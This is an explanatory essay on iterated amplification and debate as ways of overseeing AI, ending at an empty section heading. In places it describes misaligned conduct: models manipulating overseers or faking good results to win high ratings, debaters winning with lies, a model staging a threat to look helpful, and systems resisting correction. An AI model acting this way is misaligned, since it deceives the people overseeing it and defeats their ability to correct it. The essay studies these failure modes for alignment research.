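# Competitiveness claims and alignment claims in tests of iterated amplification and debate

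## How iterated amplification and debate are meant to work

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. In iterated amplification, a model learns to reproduce the answers of a person who has copies of that model as assistants, and the training then repeats with the improved model (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards each of them for winning (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*).

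Each method comes with two claims. The competitiveness claim is that the method yields systems about as capable, at about the same cost, as systems trained without safeguards. The alignment claim is that these systems try to do what their overseer intends, even where the overseer cannot check. The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, whose judgments train or check the system. The two claims are often stated together. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Paul Christiano's program that he endorsed, gives the goal as AI assistants of any degree of power that can compete with unaligned rivals and whose only aim is to help the people running them. But a system could be competitive without being aligned, or aligned but too weak for anyone to want it, so an experiment can provide evidence about one claim and not the other.

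### The missing training signal

Training a machine learning system on a task requires a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go. People can supply it for image labeling by labeling images themselves. Sometimes people can't do the task but can judge the result, as when a simulated robot attempts a backflip.

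For some tasks, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system, neither imitating people nor learning from outcomes works. A model could learn to imitate human verdicts, but those may be far from the best possible. It could also learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximize user-reported satisfaction, as an easily measured proxy for long-term benefit to society, may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that when an evaluator does not check carefully, a model might likewise learn to give answers that look good but are wrong in ways that exploit the evaluator's biases. The general problem of giving good feedback on work that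 people find hard to evaluate is usually called scalable oversight.

Amplification and debate both use AI systems to help the human evaluator. This only works if the help is easier to evaluate than the original task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of software, where confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it.

### Iterated amplification

Call the person H and the model X. One round of the loop goes like this:

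1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H may ask more of them in light of what comes back.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A. The person and the copies together form the amplified system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X).
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives the answer A directly when it receives Q. This step is distillation: one fast model learns to do what the slower team did.
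5. The improved X becomes H's assistant, and the loop starts again.

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) summarizes the procedure in a line of pseudocode, roughly X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X)). Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, answering them separately and combining the answers.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, X starts out answering at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy pieces, and X learns those answers too. The amplified system stays a little ahead of X, and X keeps learning from it. Even a small lead is enough, such as ten copies working together doing 10% better than a single copy. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and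 combines answers, and it takes H's place in producing most of the training data.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the person must be able to identify the smaller parts of a task and do the smallest ones unaided. For example, the person might recognize that defending a computer network means considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts might be telling whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

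Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself. A slow search uses a neural network's rough estimates to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, amplification has no outside score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits the question and weighs the parts. This is also how H's values are supposed to get into the model. For example, someone comparing two transit plans has to decide how to weigh cost against reach and which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that X learns these judgments along with the skill.

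Suppose a traveler asks in January where to go on vacation. H might ask one copy of X which destinations the traveler would enjoy at this time of year, another what each would cost, and a third what could go wrong. Bali looks best from the answers, but the traveler has no passport. H asks X how long a passport takes, learns that an expedited one takes two weeks, and settles on Bali. Training then teaches X to give that answer directly from the question and the traveler's details. In a later round, H can ask X "where should they go?" as a single subquestion within a larger task, such as planning a family's whole year.

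If the loop ran forever and every distillation were perfect, the model would answer as H would with the help of assistants, each of whom answers as H would with the help of assistants, and so on. Christiano named this limit HCH in 2016, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an endless tree of people consulting one another, and it defines what the training is aiming at. Even the upper part of the tree would take too many people to assemble. If every person has two assistants, the model after n perfect rounds stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and about a million after twenty. Distillation removes the need for all these people, because after each round a single model replaces everything below it.

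The competitiveness claim and the alignment claim both apply to the tree itself. The first is about how good its answers would be, and the second is about whether they would still reflect H's judgment. Christiano saw some tension between the two, because the more guarded the people in the tree are, the more likely the tree is to reflect their interests and the less it can do.

Factored cognition is the study of how much a tree of people can do, and it requires no AI. Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought described the setup in a 2018 talk. Each participant gets one question and perhaps 15 minutes, and sees only that question and the answers to whatever subquestions they ask. Nobody builds up an understanding of the whole. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that some cases looked hard, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, where an ordinary reader would draw on all the exercises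 before it. The vacation question was also on Ought's list of challenge problems, as an example of a personal question that takes a dialogue to answer.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues define the simplest form of the game as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
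4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

A single model can play both sides, as in the self-play that produced strong Go programs. Once training is over, users can stop after step 2 and take the answer without a debate. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater may also argue that the question has no clear answer, and the judge should reward this if the argument is sound.

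Irving and colleagues use the vacation question as an example. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans toward Bob because Bali sounds warmer, then toward Alice when she replies that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins and the answer is Bali. The judge might have felt sure too soon twice, first by forgetting about the passport and then by not knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide earlier.

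The exchange leaves out nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. The full case is a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain why one path might be enough. A good debater can predict which objections are likely to succeed and opens with the best one. If the passport objection fails, that is evidence that objections about jet lag and ticket prices would have failed too. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, because debaters who predict badly will miss important arguments and the answers will be worse. For ideal debaters, Irving and colleagues support this argument with a theorem from complexity theory.

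On the vacation question, the two methods need different numbers of steps, which matters for their power. An amplification tree needs about ten layers of pairwise comparisons to find the best of 1,000 destinations, while a debate needs two moves, since Bob only has to name one place better than Alice's. Christiano and colleagues also point out that an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion in amplification, while in debate a debater with a position to defend answers it.

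### What has to hold

Cotra lists three properties that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient, for amplification to work. The word in brackets marks whether each property concerns the system's performance or its intent.

1. Distillation preserves alignment. Starting from an aligned overseer, narrow training techniques can produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, with no misaligned aims added and nothing important lost from what the overseer values. (Intent)
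2. Amplification preserves alignment. There is a way of calling an aligned model many times, as part of a larger system, that reliably avoids introducing misaligned aims. (Intent)
3. People can amplify to arbitrarily high capability. Above some threshold of general ability, a person with unlimited time and memory and similarly able assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and at least some human experts are above that threshold. (Performance)

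Cotra treats cost separately. A finished model should cost about as much to run as any other, because it is an ordinary learned model that was trained in an unusual way. How much it would cost to train is an open question.

The debate paper rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, and adds three things one can hope for if it is true:

- In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. (Intent)
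- In every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on by changing alone, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. (Intent)
- Training by something like self-play can find approximate equilibria, and is stable around them. (Both)
- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as strong as unrestricted AI, that is, AI trained with no safety measures. (Performance)

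These labels simplify the items they describe. The claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute is about the game and its judge. If it is true, training rewards honest play, but concluding that the trained system is trying to be honest when no judge is watching takes a further step. Trainability has both labels because it can fail in two ways. Training may never reach strong play, which limits performance, or it may reach honest play and then lose it. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because neither tells any, and stay that way until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

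Cotra's conditions on intent must hold in every round, because each round trains on the output of a system built from the previous round's model. A model that has drifted from its overseer's aims then helps train its successor, and decomposing questions well does not by itself undo the drift. Critics doubt that either step preserves alignment.

### What GPT-3 changed

In 2018 nobody could run either method on questions like the one about the vacation. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm and gave the model puzzles about graphs and permutations, while Irving and colleagues had programs argue about images of handwritten digits. In 2019 Irving and Askell still thought real debates in natural language were well beyond what AI could do, and proposed that people play the debaters in the meantime.

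*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable parameters trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. After this training, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks it had no special training for. Prompting means putting an instruction or some worked examples (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3) into the text that the model continues, without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of one task, usually thousands or more, which changes the parameters.

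A pretrained model could now take part in these schemes in plain English. It could answer subquestions as an assistant or argue as a debater, and Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* teaches programmers to set up GPT-3 for both roles. It could also be a critic. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to write critiques that describe what is wrong with an answer, which a human evaluator reads before judging the answer. A critique is much like the first reply in a debate, except that no one responds to it.

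The technique an experimenter chooses determines how much of a scheme the experiment includes. When a prompted model answers subquestions and someone combines the answers, the experiment includes a single amplification step. No model learns from the combined answers, so there is no distillation and the experiment doesn't test Cotra's condition on it. Similarly, prompted debaters haven't been trained to win, so how they argue is weak evidence about what the game would reward at equilibrium.

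## The competitiveness claim: matching AI trained without safeguards

A safe method of training AI does little good if nobody uses it. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) describes Christiano's reasoning that if an unsafe system does a task better or more cheaply than an aligned one, competition gives developers a reason to build the unsafe one. Christiano, who commented on part of that summary, hoped that developers would use iterated amplification whenever they trained a system with deep learning, and that the resulting systems would look much like the unaligned ones they would have trained otherwise.

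Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, splits competitiveness in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train its system this way without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if training succeeds, could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A method that needs years of expert judgments might fail on training competitiveness and still produce an excellent system. Hubinger also assesses each proposal for outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues it). A proposal to do nothing would be safe, since it has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but it would be useless because it wouldn't change what would have happened anyway.

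*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competitiveness on performance, cost and date, meaning how soon a system can be ready. If the first very capable system quickly gains a decisive advantage, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even with a system twice as good at half the price. Kokotajlo rates iterated amplification as decent on date and weaker on cost and performance, but offers this as a quick impression, without an argument.

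Full competitiveness may also be more than safety requires. Carlsmith's definition of success in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* doesn't include keeping up with extremely incautious developers. Christiano, commenting on the 2020 summary, similarly allows that aligned systems might be good enough to help people in important ways even if they don't make full use of the available techniques, data and computing power.

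### Three claims of different strength

"Competitive" can stand for any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. The scheme beats the same model answering alone.
2. Repeated use of the scheme reaches any level of capability.
3. The resulting system matches the best one that anyone could train without safeguards, at a similar cost.

An experimenter can easily test whether a scheme beats the lone model by giving both the same questions and comparing their scores. But the scheme usually uses more computation, which alone could explain a gain. If a decomposition takes 30 calls to the model, a fairer baseline would let the lone model answer 30 times and take its most common answer.

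No single comparison can show that repeating the process can bring a model to any level of capability, however high. An experimenter would need to run many rounds, compare each round's model with the previous one, and use questions so hard that the early models fail them. Improvement could still stop after many successful rounds, so the claim also needs an argument that nothing blocks further progress.

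Testing whether these schemes can match the best unsafe system requires training a model for comparison by the best available method, with no safety constraint and about the same data and computation, and then comparing both scores and costs. A prompted model that splits a question into parts might beat the same model answering directly and still lose to a copy fine-tuned on correct answers. Most experiments on these schemes with GPT-3-era models compare them only with the same model answering directly.

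The toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues in 2018 used a stronger baseline, a model trained directly on the correct answers to their five kinds of puzzle. Both methods solved the puzzles, but amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The extra computation per question went into producing the training answers, which took 3 to 10 calls each to the model and to its imitation of H. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples from its expert of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

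That is a good result for competitiveness, but it depends on using puzzles that one short program could split into parts and another could solve. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They designed amplification for tasks where nobody has correct answers to train the rival system on or to score the two systems with.

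### Whether hard questions can be split

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example of how splitting a question into parts lets a person and a question-answering system answer it together when the system couldn't alone. The system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. It can explain how to measure solubility, and it can give the amounts that dissolve in a liter of water, which are 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks it for these facts can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

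Amplification assumes that something like this is possible for hard questions too. Christiano and colleagues require only that the copies help "at all", so the improvement over a single copy can be small. The collaboration can also be slow, so the copies can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel. Office politics aren't a problem either, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite lacking these advantages, which Christiano and colleagues take as support for the assumption.

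This weak condition isn't enough to show that repetition can reach any given level of capability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* adds the condition that each round must gain more from amplification than it loses in distillation. For example, if amplification makes a system 10% better and distillation then makes it 10% worse, the model ends the round at 99% of where it started, even though the copies helped.

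The gains also can't shrink too quickly. If the net gain is 10% in the first round and halves each round after that, the model improves in every round but never reaches 22% above its starting point.

*Capability amplification* calls whatever might cause such a plateau an obstruction. An obstruction is a line between weaker and stronger systems that amplification can't cross, because nothing built out of the systems below the line is as good as any system above it. In Christiano's example, the tree has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each person in it works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps nobody can learn general relativity that quickly. The tree would then have to write a textbook that no one in it understands, with the understanding somehow spread over many people who each contribute a few sentences. Christiano thought this sounded like a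 hard problem.

Hubinger similarly worries that amplification will fall short on performance if hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce. But only the people who supply the training data have to be good at breaking problems down, and a developer can select and train them. Hubinger also thinks imitating human language will probably be efficient enough for training a system to do decision-making and other mostly intellectual work, but not fine motor control. Whether this limitation matters depends on which jobs people most want AI to do.

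### What the tree costs

Suppose that every question splits into five subquestions, and that the tree has four levels below the top. If each question takes one call to a model, the total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls.

A fifth level would raise the total from 781 calls to 3,906. The rules for building such a tree fit in a paragraph, but the number of calls grows exponentially with depth. A developer who needs 781 calls to produce each answer would struggle to compete with one who needs a single call.

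Distillation is supposed to reduce the 781 calls to one. If no round loses anything, one call to the model after the fifth round can replace all 781. Nobody builds the full tree, because each training answer in that round takes only five calls to the current model, plus the work of splitting the question and combining the answers.

One call to the trained model then has to replace 781, but it doesn't have to repeat all their steps. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to find its own way to the answer, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient. Experiments have to show how much performance is lost in training the model to do this. If the loss is large, users have to choose between a cheaper but worse model and a better tree that costs hundreds of times as much to run. A prompted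 experiment runs every call in the tree, so a higher score doesn't show that the scheme can compete on cost.

Errors also accumulate in large trees. In the 2018 puzzles, the amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of difficulty than the model was on the level below, because one correct answer required several correct subanswers. If the top answer in the 781-call tree depends on all 625 answers at the bottom, and each is independently right 99.9% of the time, there is only about a 54% chance that all of them are right. One remedy is to ask several copies the same subquestion and take the majority answer. With three copies per subquestion, each question leads to 15 calls instead of five, and the tree grows from 781 calls to 54,241.

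### The PSPACE theorem

The main theoretical argument that debate can reach high capability comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, give the debaters unlimited computing power, and ask which yes-or-no questions a debate could settle. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Three classes of questions matter here:

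- P contains the questions that a fast program can answer by itself.
- NP contains the questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a fast program can check. Finding the evidence may be very hard.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The memory can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns, if both sides play perfectly, is in PSPACE.

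A fast judge working alone can answer the questions in P. With one debater to supply evidence, the judge can also settle those in NP. An opponent who replies extends the range further. Suppose Alice makes a statement x in favor of "yes" and Bob replies with y. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has some x that convinces the judge H whatever Bob says. In symbols, for a question q:

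∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". More turns add more of these symbols, always alternating. By a standard result, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this alternating form with a limited number of turns. This gives the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play in a debate of limited length gives the right answer.

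Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers as an example. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half where her count is false, she splits that one, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
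|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it isn't, and Bob wins. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but because her total was false, the count for at least one half had to be false at every step. If she had said six and split it truthfully each time, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

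The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test one number at the end. For the roughly 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, that means about 100 additions and one test. Bob's job is much harder because he has to know which half's count is false, so the debaters must be able to count the primes themselves. Debate lets a weak judge supervise such debaters, but it doesn't reduce the resources needed to build them.

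Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the limits on what debate can do might come only from the models and how well people can train them, not from the judge. The theorem concerns how far debate can go, and doesn't establish whether a system trained this way would match an unsafe rival with similar resources.

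It also assumes perfect play and a judge that never makes mistakes. One can choose a new judge program for each problem, but human judges bring their own habits, including belief bias, a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. Irving and colleagues think that above some standard of judging, only the models' abilities limit debate, and that experiments are needed to find out whether people meet that standard. People may also be unable to spell out how they weigh many pieces of informal evidence, which is much harder than adding up counts of primes.

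The halving trick works for a long simulation if each step follows exactly from the last, but it can fail if the steps are partly random. A dishonest debater can then choose the random outcome of each step so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are part of the question, but Irving and colleagues suspect that no practical system could learn to play that version of debate.

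### Whether debaters can learn to play well

A winning strategy can exist even if no training process can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap mathematically. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule, only a set of rules that includes it. In each round, a debater called the Proposer answers a question and defends the answer, a Responder argues against it, and both learn the verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

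In this model, a debater can keep winning with wrong answers. In one constructed case, both debaters minimize the number of rounds they could lose against the worst possible opponent. The Proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds in total on average, however long training lasts, but its answers are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. This happens because a Proposer with an irrefutable case beats any Responder, so all Responders are equally good by this worst-case standard, including one that lets false answers through. If the Responder's score leaves out the rounds that no Responder could have won, the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

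That repair doesn't always help. In another example, the right answer is the same for every question but one, and the debaters can know this from the start. However, the Proposer can defend the right answer safely only by guessing a hidden detail of the judge's rule, which is different for each question. A Proposer that cares only about winning has no safe reason to prefer the right answer, and in the worst case it gets half of the questions wrong. Debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

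Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperators share the goal of making few mistakes, and since nobody reveals the true answers, the verdicts can't directly reward them for achieving it. Irving and colleagues decided against rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the two could agree on consistent lies if honesty wasn't defined first. The cooperative result therefore assumes some of the good intent that debate is supposed to produce.

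Debaters can make many more mistakes when the judge is sometimes wrong. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, no matter how many rounds they play. If the judge gets 100 verdicts wrong on average, every strategy leads to at least 150 expected mistakes. In learning by debate, the learner's error rate may never fall to the rate of errors in the feedback, as it can in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess.

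The researchers deliberately built all of these as worst cases. The cases show that the PSPACE theorem isn't enough to establish that trained debaters would be strong, but not that debate training would fail in practice. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that the theorem describes the right kind of strength. They think AI's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from facts about the world that people haven't learned. A debater with this advantage would have to convince a judge of things the judge has no way to compute.

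### What training for debate might cost

Irving and colleagues worry that debate could make models weaker even if the judging goes well. Debating may take more of a model's capacity than knowing the answer. A model trained for debate would then perform worse than a model of the same size trained some other way, and developers would be less likely to use it.

Irving and colleagues give two reasons to expect the loss to be small, though they had no measurements to support them. Training a model for answers alone often needs extra machinery anyway, such as a second network used only during training. Looking for objections is also a good way to think, and a strong model might learn to do it without any debate. They also argue that people may not want to use answers that nobody can explain, and could wait for debate to produce strong systems if the delay is acceptable. This is an argument for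 accepting the loss, and it only helps if rivals are willing to wait as well.

Debate also needs human judges. A rival could train its systems by self-play in a simulated world that has little to do with human goals. This may be unsafe, but it could produce experience much faster than asking people questions. To save human time, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judges' verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They still thought competing with purely simulated training might be hard.

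## The alignment claim: keeping to the overseer's intent

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. The usual name for this is intent alignment. Christiano still used this definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where the stock example of misalignment was a system that wants the world to contain many paperclips while people want humanity to flourish.

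The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. For example, an assistant that buys apples for H because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges, because it is trying to do what H wants. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what H wants, and would ask about the fruit if the choice seemed important enough to justify interrupting H.

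Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine learning system to "try" to do something, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. For a very weak system, such as one that can't recognize or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether it is trying to do what H wants.

Correct answers are limited evidence of alignment, because a system with aims of its own can also give them, either because the truth doesn't conflict with those aims or because a good record will get it more freedom later. A system with good intent can also get answers wrong, as the apple buyer does.

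Honesty is closer to alignment but not the same thing. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) treat it as a key step toward alignment. An honest model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences also tells its overseer what they are. Barnes and Christiano focus on harm from misalignment rather than incompetence, so in the cases they consider, the model knows that an action is dangerous and that people won't like the result. An overseer who knew everything the model knows could foresee the danger too, and could train the model not to make such plans. But if nobody asked the right question, a model could answer every question truthfully while working toward something its overseer would reject.

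### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment fails when the training objective is bad, and inner alignment fails when the model pursues something other than that objective. Christiano warns against equating a system's motives with the objective it was trained on. Evolution optimized people for reproductive fitness, but people don't go through life trying to maximize it.

Suppose a model learns to recommend vacations, and in every training example the best destination happened to be the most expensive one within the traveler's budget. A model that learned to spend the budget would give the same answers on these examples as one that learned to please the traveler, so their training scores would be identical. Their answers would differ for a traveler who would be happiest at a cheap campsite.

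In iterated amplification, outer alignment depends on the team of H and the copies, because the next model learns from their answers. If the copies mislead H, even a perfect imitation of the team will be misaligned. Inner alignment becomes an issue in distillation, when a new model learns to reproduce the team's answers. Because each model helps train the next, an inner alignment failure in one round becomes an outer alignment problem in the following round.

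In debate, outer alignment depends on whether a debater needs to give an honest and useful answer to convince the judge. Inner alignment depends on the goal the debater learned in training, which may be to tell the truth, to say whatever wins, or to achieve something else that winning happens to serve. Debaters with these different goals behave alike as long as honesty wins, but they may behave differently when users skip the debate and take the answer directly, because there is no opponent to make honesty the best way to win.

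### Amplification as an induction

The argument that amplification keeps a system aligned has the form of a mathematical induction. The first premise is that A[0], the first trained model, is aligned with H. The other two are Cotra's conditions on intent, which are that amplifying an aligned A[n], the model after n more rounds, produces an aligned team, and that distilling an aligned team produces an aligned A[n+1]. If all three premises are true, every model in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes.

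*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains why the training uses such small steps. A model rewarded for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions might discover strategies that no person would think of, but the outcome that scores best could be disastrous. Imitating a human expert is less risky because it keeps the model within known human behavior, but this also limits what the model can do. Amplification is supposed to avoid this tradeoff. Each distillation uses only narrow methods such as imitation, and the gains in ability come from a person working with several copies of the model.

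The starting premise looks like the easiest to satisfy because the first model learns only from what H does alone, though it will learn H's faults too. H has to be trying to help the user and keep the user in control, so the scheme wouldn't work with a religious fanatic as H. A reader made this point in the comments on Armstrong (2018), *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a detailed early critique.

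Most of Armstrong's doubts concern the amplification premise. On a very large task, H has to rely on the copies to summarize information and to predict what each policy would do. The phrasing of a summary can push H toward almost any decision, even if everything in it is true. A bias shared by all the copies is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. H's preferences are also incomplete and partly contradictory, so the way the copies present a choice may determine what H ends up wanting.

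A copy that works on one small part of a task may also lack the context to know what would be helpful. Suppose it is driving somebody to an important meeting and there is a pigeon on the road. To decide whether it may run the bird over, the copy needs to know whether this is an ordinary city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. But giving every copy the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the task. A commenter who had been working with Ought replied that splitting up a task leaves a record of small questions that people can read. Researchers could trace a failure to the question where it began and test the morally difficult questions with special care, though this gets harder after distillation.

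Armstrong has no real objection to the distillation premise and considers it a matter for experiment. A reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* argued in the comments that the scheme is safe if the new model learns by imitating the team, but unsafe if it learns by trying to maximize rewards from the team. A model that maximizes approval has an incentive to find answers that please the team without being good.

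Rewarding a model for each action, instead of for eventual consequences, doesn't automatically solve this. Another reader worried that such a model might create a threat in order to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested basing the reward on how much a person thinks each action improves the situation. If creating the threat makes things six points worse and defeating it makes them six points better, the model gains nothing overall.

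Armstrong describes how pressure to please H could also arise by accident. H asks many copies for a plan, each with a different random seed, and stops as soon as one proposes something H likes. The next model learns to produce likable plans quickly. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating H, who would have only those same models to check them with.

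### Armstrong's objection and the problem of small losses

Armstrong's main objection is that "preserving alignment" isn't a valid concept, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it had that power, it might get rid of spam by getting rid of most mail. Even people aren't unconditionally aligned with themselves, since others can get them to act against their own interests in many situations.

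Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts, and let P[n] be the set of policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that if A[n] is aligned on T[n] when choosing from P[n], some process could probably guarantee that A[n+1] is also aligned on those tasks when limited to those policies.

But A[n+1] is trained so that it can be given harder tasks, T[n+1], and more options, P[n+1]. It needs to be aligned on those tasks when it uses those options, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. The induction fails because "aligned" means something different at each step.

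Even if the steps connect, each one has to be very reliable. Suppose each step preserves alignment with 99% probability and failures are independent. The chance that alignment survives n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Each round has two steps, amplification and distillation, so 100 steps are only 50 rounds. For alignment to have a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps, each step would have to preserve it about 99.9% of the time.

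Failures at different steps may not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that the whole method has a flaw, and the flaw would show up in the first step or not at all, then alignment has a 99% chance of lasting through all 100 steps. But the risk could grow from step to step, as the models become more capable and H understands less of what they do. The calculation also assumes that nothing restores alignment after a failure.

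### The reply from corrigibility

Christiano (2017) had argued a year earlier, in *Corrigibility*, that small failures can repair themselves. He uses the word "corrigibility" for a broad kind of helpfulness, in which a system helps people find and correct the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed about its behavior, and leaves them in effective control. He thinks the induction should be about this property. In the discussion of Armstrong's critique, one commenter called corrigibility central to the scheme and regretted that *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* had left it out.

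This partly answers Armstrong because corrigibility depends less on the task. A system doesn't need an accurate model of H's values to predict that H wants it to turn off when H presses the off button, or that H doesn't want it to lie. More capable systems should be better at such predictions, so Christiano thinks corrigibility shouldn't become harder to preserve as a system's capability grows.

Corrigibility also changes how small losses accumulate. A corrigible system that is slightly wrong about H's preferences still knows that H would want the error fixed, so it helps to fix it and prefers to build successors that are closer to what H wants. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. As a made-up example, suppose each round adds one unit of error to the models' picture of what H wants. Without correction, there are 100 units of error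 after 100 rounds. If H and the models remove half of the accumulated error at the end of every round, the error left after each correction never exceeds one unit.

Christiano accepts that a large enough error can still produce a system that resists correction, after which nothing pulls it back. Corrigibility lets one treat failures as separate events and stop worrying about slight drift. The 0.99ⁿ calculation therefore still applies, but only to failures large enough to destroy corrigibility.

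The reason a system accepts correction also matters. A system could accept correction only because it shares H's long-term goals and expects correction to serve them. If its goals turn out to differ slightly from H's, it has a reason to resist. Christiano instead wants systems that turn off because that is what H prefers at the moment.

Armstrong remained doubtful after repeatedly failing to make a strong form of corrigibility work, and noted that corrigibility doesn't resolve the contradictions in human values. The commenter who brought it up conceded that corrigibility may be as hard to learn as values. Christiano also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it is more capable. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather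 than be a principle it might one day reconsider.

Christiano concedes that a system which learns corrigibility from training may not be corrigible in situations unlike its training, and that corrigibility alone does not adequately protect against this. So the reply supports the amplification premise more than the distillation premise. It gives a reason why a corrigible team could keep to the overseer's intent, but the team is corrigible only if distillation has already produced corrigible models.

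### When truth-telling wins a debate

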